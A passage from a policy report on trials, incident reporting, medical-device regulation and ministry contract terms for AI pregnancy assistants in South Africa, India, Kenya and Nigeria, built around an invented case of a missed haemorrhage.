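Withholding the service would be hard to justify if researchers already knew it saved lives. The PROMPTS result shows that they don't know this for emergencies, and the assistant might also do harm. Giving it to everyone before there is better evidence is also an experiment, but without a comparison group to reveal any harm.

The comparison group should get the usual care, plus a list of danger signs and a number to call. This may shrink the measured benefit, but it shows what the assistant adds to a cheap and simple alternative, which is more useful to know. An interviewer who learns that a woman in either group has a danger sign should refer her to care immediately.

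Researchers can also leave the service open to everyone and randomly choose whom to encourage to use it. In a Ugandan study of Viamo's recorded health line, Innovations for Poverty Action (2024) gave one randomly chosen group of women a personal introduction, a practice call and reminders. The other women got no encouragement but could still call for free. The drawback is that the groups differ less in use than they would if only one had access. If the difference is half as large, the trial needs about four times as many people.

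People in the comparison group may already be asking ChatGPT for advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which examined real conversations in four countries, including India and Nigeria, rated 33% to 48% of exchanges about symptoms or care as high-risk. A trial could therefore find no difference because both groups were getting bad advice. Interviewers should ask participants in both groups what other tools they used.

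Comparisons between two versions of a service deserve the same care as a formal trial. MATRI's partner organisations randomly assigned users to versions on their own platform, and the university researchers received only data without names. The researchers' ethics board decided that analysing this data didn't count as research on human subjects. That may be correct under the board's rules, but a woman whose assigned version misses her haemorrhage is in the same danger whether or not the comparison counts as research. An operator that assigns thousands of pregnant women to different versions should get an independent ethics review before it starts, even if no rule requires one.

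## Reporting incidents to ministries, regulators and model suppliers

An operator that finds a serious incident has to report it outside the organisation, even if it can repair its own assistant, because other services may have the same fault and an operator investigating itself may be too lenient. Some countries set a legal deadline for this report.

In an invented case in South Africa, a woman who is seven months pregnant tells a WhatsApp assistant in isiZulu on 3 November that she is bleeding heavily. The assistant tells her to go to hospital, but when she replies that the bleeding has slowed, it tells her to rest. The system closes the case without alerting a nurse. She reaches hospital the next morning and survives, but her baby dies. The operator learns what happened on 6 November from a follow-up call.

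### The first days

SAHPRA, South Africa's health products regulator, lists the deadlines for reporting medical device incidents in its *FAQs*. The licence holder has 48 hours to report a serious threat to public health, 10 calendar days to report a death or a serious decline in someone's health, and 30 days to report an event that did no serious harm but might if it happened again. Each period starts when the licence holder becomes aware of the event, so it is safest to assume that it started with the nurse's call.

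| When | Whom to tell |
|---|---|
| At once | The clinical lead, and the person who can switch the assistant to scripted replies |
| Same day | The woman, in a private call, and any other users who received similar advice |
| Within 24 hours | The health ministry's named contact and the model supplier |
| By 8 November | The regulator, if the fault may still be endangering other users |
| By 16 November | The regulator, in any other case |
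| Within 30 days | Other operators, in a short notice about the fault and the repair |

Only the two deadlines for the regulator come from SAHPRA. The others are sensible targets that a ministry can write into its contract.

### A sample report

The operator doesn't need proof that the assistant caused the death before it reports. SAHPRA asks for reports of suspected events and accepts an incomplete first report, followed by updates and a final report. A first report might look like this:

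| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Initial, 7 November 2026. Update due 21 November |
| Service | Pregnancy assistant on WhatsApp. Model A, version 3.2. Prompt 14, in use since 20 October |
| Event | 3 November, 21:10, in isiZulu. A user seven months pregnant reported heavy bleeding. The assistant advised hospital, then withdrew the advice when she said the bleeding had slowed |
| Outcome | Admitted 4 November with severe blood loss. Mother recovering, baby died |
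| How the operator learned | Follow-up call, 6 November |
| Cause | Not confirmed. Unknown whether earlier care would have saved the baby |
| Others at risk | Clinicians read all 212 conversations since 20 October that mention bleeding and found two more withdrawals. Both women are now in care |
| Action | Scripted replies to all messages about bleeding since 6 November, 15:00 |
| Contact | Clinical lead, with a direct phone number |

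Investigators need the model and prompt versions to reproduce the fault and to identify which other users were exposed to it, much as they need a batch number to trace a faulty medicine. The report leaves out the woman's name and number, and investigators can ask for the conversation separately.

### Who investigates, and how other services find out

SAHPRA can order a recall or a design change and, in severe cases, suspend a product's authorisation. The operator will still do most of the early investigation because it holds the logs. The ministry should therefore appoint a clinician who works for neither the operator nor the supplier, and give that person the whole conversation and the routing record. The investigator can have testers repeat the conversation several times on the same version to see whether the fault lies in the model, the prompt or the software around them.

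Device regulators warn users through a *field safety notice*, in which the manufacturer describes the fault, the danger and what to do about it. This works for an insulin pump, since every hospital with that pump gets the notice. But two assistants built on the same language model are separate products, so a notice about one might not reach the operator of the other. The model's supplier may have no duty to pass on the warning, because South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, doesn't treat a general-purpose model as a medical device. If operators download the model and run it themselves, the supplier may not know who they are.

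The operator should send its own one-page notice to the supplier, the regulator and every similar service it knows of. The most useful attachment is an invented test conversation that reproduces the fault. Services that use other models should also run this test, because Mittal and colleagues found that assistants on all three models they tested withdrew emergency advice.

### Whether the law treats an assistant as a medical device

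| | Does a pregnancy assistant count? | Deadline for reporting serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Yes, if someone has adapted the model to a medical purpose | 48 hours or 10 days |
| India | Probably, if it sorts cases by urgency or suggests a diagnosis | 15 days, or immediately if the software may be unsafe |
| Kenya | Probably, though the status of the newest guideline is uncertain | "In a timely manner" |
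| Nigeria | Unclear | Set by general guidelines for devices |

South Africa has the clearest definition of when a language model counts as a medical device. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) classifies a model as a device once someone adapts it to a specific medical purpose, even if only with an instruction prompt. Its examples include a symptom-checking chatbot for patients.

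Complying is harder. SAHPRA hasn't started registering individual devices, so a company applies for a licence and lists its products. For the two higher risk classes, it also needs approval from one of six foreign regulators or the World Health Organization (WHO), which a small isiZulu service is unlikely to have. SAHPRA acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that any supplier has met the documentation requirements for a product built on another company's language model. Applicants who can't meet a requirement can ask whether SAHPRA will accept the best available information. Anyone can report an incident, including an operator without a licence.

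The *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), from India's regulator, CDSCO, covers software intended for triage. An assistant that triages emergencies in pregnancy would probably fall into Class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, because a mistake could be fatal and its users have no clinician beside them. The guidance exempts software meant only for education or general wellness, which gives operators a reason to call an assistant "health education" even when women use it to decide whether to go to hospital. A ministry should therefore check what users ask the assistant rather than rely on its label.

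Under the same guidance, a new version that affects safety needs approval before release. Suppliers can retire the old version at short notice, which could leave an operator without an approved model. The guidance explains existing rules and has no legal force of its own.

Kenya's *Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* (2022) include software in the definition of a medical device and require counties to report serious adverse events within 24 hours. But they define an adverse event as something that happens during treatment with a pharmaceutical product, which doesn't cover a harmful text message. The rules also require companies to report serious device incidents "in a timely manner", a duty that fits better but sets no number of days. The national reporting system is for products that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board has authorised, so it may miss an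 assistant that was never submitted for authorisation.

The Board has written a newer guideline for medical software, but accounts of its status conflict. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called it a draft on 16 April. The Star (2026) reported on 22 April that the Board had published it the week before, but *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) described it as still being drafted on 6 May. Ngugi lists symptom checkers among the software the guideline covers, and Ouma reports that manufacturers would have to send the Board annual updates. An operator in Kenya should ask the Board in writing which version applies.

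NAFDAC, Nigeria's medicines agency, has separate incident forms for companies and end users in its *Adverse Events Reporting Guidelines for Medical Devices, IVDs and Related Products* (2025). An operator in Nigeria should report serious harm on the company form and ask NAFDAC whether it considers the assistant a medical device. In October 2026, Ghana, where Nurse Mary is already in use, was still revising its digital health strategy to include AI, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence*.

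Medical-device rules don't help a farmer who loses a grant because an assistant gave him the wrong deadline. They may help if the bad advice was about a sick cow, since the Indian and South African definitions of a device include products for animals. A general AI law could cover the lost grant, but Kenya had none in force in mid-2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Its Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading in April, and Mzalendo's tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), lists no date for a second.

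### What data protection law adds

Data protection law covers leaked messages but not bad advice, so the death in the example isn't a data breach. If a nurse sent the woman's conversation to a stranger, that would be one. The data protection acts in Kenya and Nigeria give an operator 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. South Africa's act requires notice to the regulator and the people affected as soon as reasonably possible. India's rules, published in November 2025, also set 72 hours for a full account, but that duty was not due to start until May 2027. India's cybersecurity agency already requires data breaches to be reported within six hours.

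Safety rules and privacy can also conflict. Kenya's bill would make providers of high-risk AI systems keep inputs and outputs for five years, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. Operators that now delete messages after six months would have to keep them for the full five years, including questions about abortion or violence. A Board official told The Star that developers must show that they store data in Kenya and don't share it with third parties. A service that sends each question to a foreign model supplier probably couldn't comply.

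### International schemes

No international body investigates incidents like the one in the example. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, the type of AI behind many assistants, recommends that governments require independent audits once such a model is widely used, but operators can't file reports under this guidance.

HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, runs a network in which national regulators share early warnings about AI in health. The network could carry a warning from South Africa to India, but only if both countries' regulators take part and the South African regulator hears of the incident.

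The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. A shared format lets regulators combine reports from different countries, but it doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

The OECD also tracks AI incidents in the news, and the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, relies heavily on press reports too. Neither can show how often assistants cause harm in Africa or South Asia, because a journalist is unlikely to hear about, for example, a stillbirth that followed a WhatsApp message in isiZulu. A small number of entries from these regions would therefore not show that harm is rare there.

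### What medicine and vaccine reporting can teach

The Kenyan rules for reporting on medicines require each county to appoint a pharmacist to coordinate safety reports, and each company to appoint a pharmacist, resident in Kenya, as the Board's single point of contact. Health workers must report suspected drug reactions immediately. Few language-model assistants have anyone in these roles, though the county pharmacists could also take reports about assistants.

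Even with such systems, most harm goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies, mostly from wealthier countries, and found that a median of 94% of side effects were never reported. The circumcision clinics in Mozambique, a setting closer to these services, also left most complications out of their reports.

Training can increase reporting. In a 2006 trial in Portugal, Figueiras and colleagues found that teaching sessions raised doctors' reporting of drug side effects about tenfold. The effect was largest in the first few months, so an operator should repeat the training. It should also tell people who report incidents what it did in response.

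Vaccine programmes treat too few reports as a warning. The WHO expects a working system to receive at least 10 reports a year of problems after vaccination for every 100,000 infants. A ministry could do the same for assistants by comparing the incidents an operator reports with the failure rate in a random sample of conversations. If the sample points to hundreds of serious failures a month and the operator reports none, the ministry should ask the operator why.

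### Mandatory or blame-free reporting

The case for mandatory reporting is that an operator that admits a death can lose its contract, and usually nobody else knows about the conversation with the assistant. Kenya's rules make it an offence for companies and health workers not to report serious adverse events.

But if operators must report only the failures they know about, they have a reason not to look for them. In the earlier sampling example, clinicians who read a month's sample of conversations found 14 serious failures. Under South Africa's definition, which includes near misses, that could mean 14 reports a month. An operator that read no conversations would not have to file any and would look safer.

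Blame-free reporting removes some of the fear of admitting a mistake. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilots report them promptly. A nurse who closed a case too early might report it if given similar protection. But an operator could use confidentiality to hide a fault from the families it harmed.

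A mix of mandatory and confidential reporting is probably best. Operators should have to report deaths, serious harm and any fault that is still endangering users, and the family should always be told. Near misses can go to the ministry in a confidential monthly summary, grouped by cause. Operators should be penalised for hiding incidents or failing to look for them, so the law or the contract has to require them to make follow-up calls and check a random sample, as well as submit reports.

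### Contract terms a ministry can demand

A ministry can set conditions for the operator without a new law, because the operator usually needs to use the ministry's name, guidelines and clinics.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Logs | Within 24 hours of an incident, the ministry's investigator can read the full conversation, the routing record and the versions in use |
| Model changes | The operator gives 60 days' notice and shares its test results before release. If a supplier forces a faster change, it tells the ministry the same day |
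| Incidents | The ministry hears of deaths and serious harm within 24 hours, and of near misses every month |
| Suspension | A named official can order scripted replies within an hour, in one language or all of them, without first proving fault. The helpdesk stays open |
| Handover | If the operator closes, the ministry receives the prompts, tests and guideline library, and the phone numbers of users who agreed to this |
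| Money | Before launch, the operator sets aside enough to pay for 12 months of monitoring after the grant ends |

A small operator can't promise anything its supplier won't provide. It probably can't make a large AI company change its standard terms, but it can keep its own record of every model version or choose a downloaded model that changes only when the operator updates it. Several ministries negotiating together might persuade a supplier to name a contact for incidents and to warn all its health customers about a confirmed fault.

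If the ministry runs the assistant itself, it would be enforcing these terms against its own staff, so another body, such as the device regulator or a health ombud, should have the power to read logs and suspend the service.

### Paying for oversight after the grant

Donors often pay for pilots but not for maintenance and oversight, according to a briefing by the non-profit Living Goods described in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026). These costs can be modest. At the lower fee used earlier, the monthly review of 1,000 conversations would cost about $21,600 a year, plus nurses' time for follow-up calls.

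The aid cuts of 2025 showed how suddenly funding can stop. In March the United States announced that it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency, and in July it closed the agency. It also ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many countries use to estimate maternal deaths. There is little documentation of how many assistants lost nurses or reviewers. An operator can cut both without users noticing, because the model keeps answering.

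The contract should therefore require that, when the reserve falls to three months of funding and there is no new funder, the operator stop enrolling people, tell users when the assistant will close, switch them to scripted messages, and give them the phone number of a staffed clinic.
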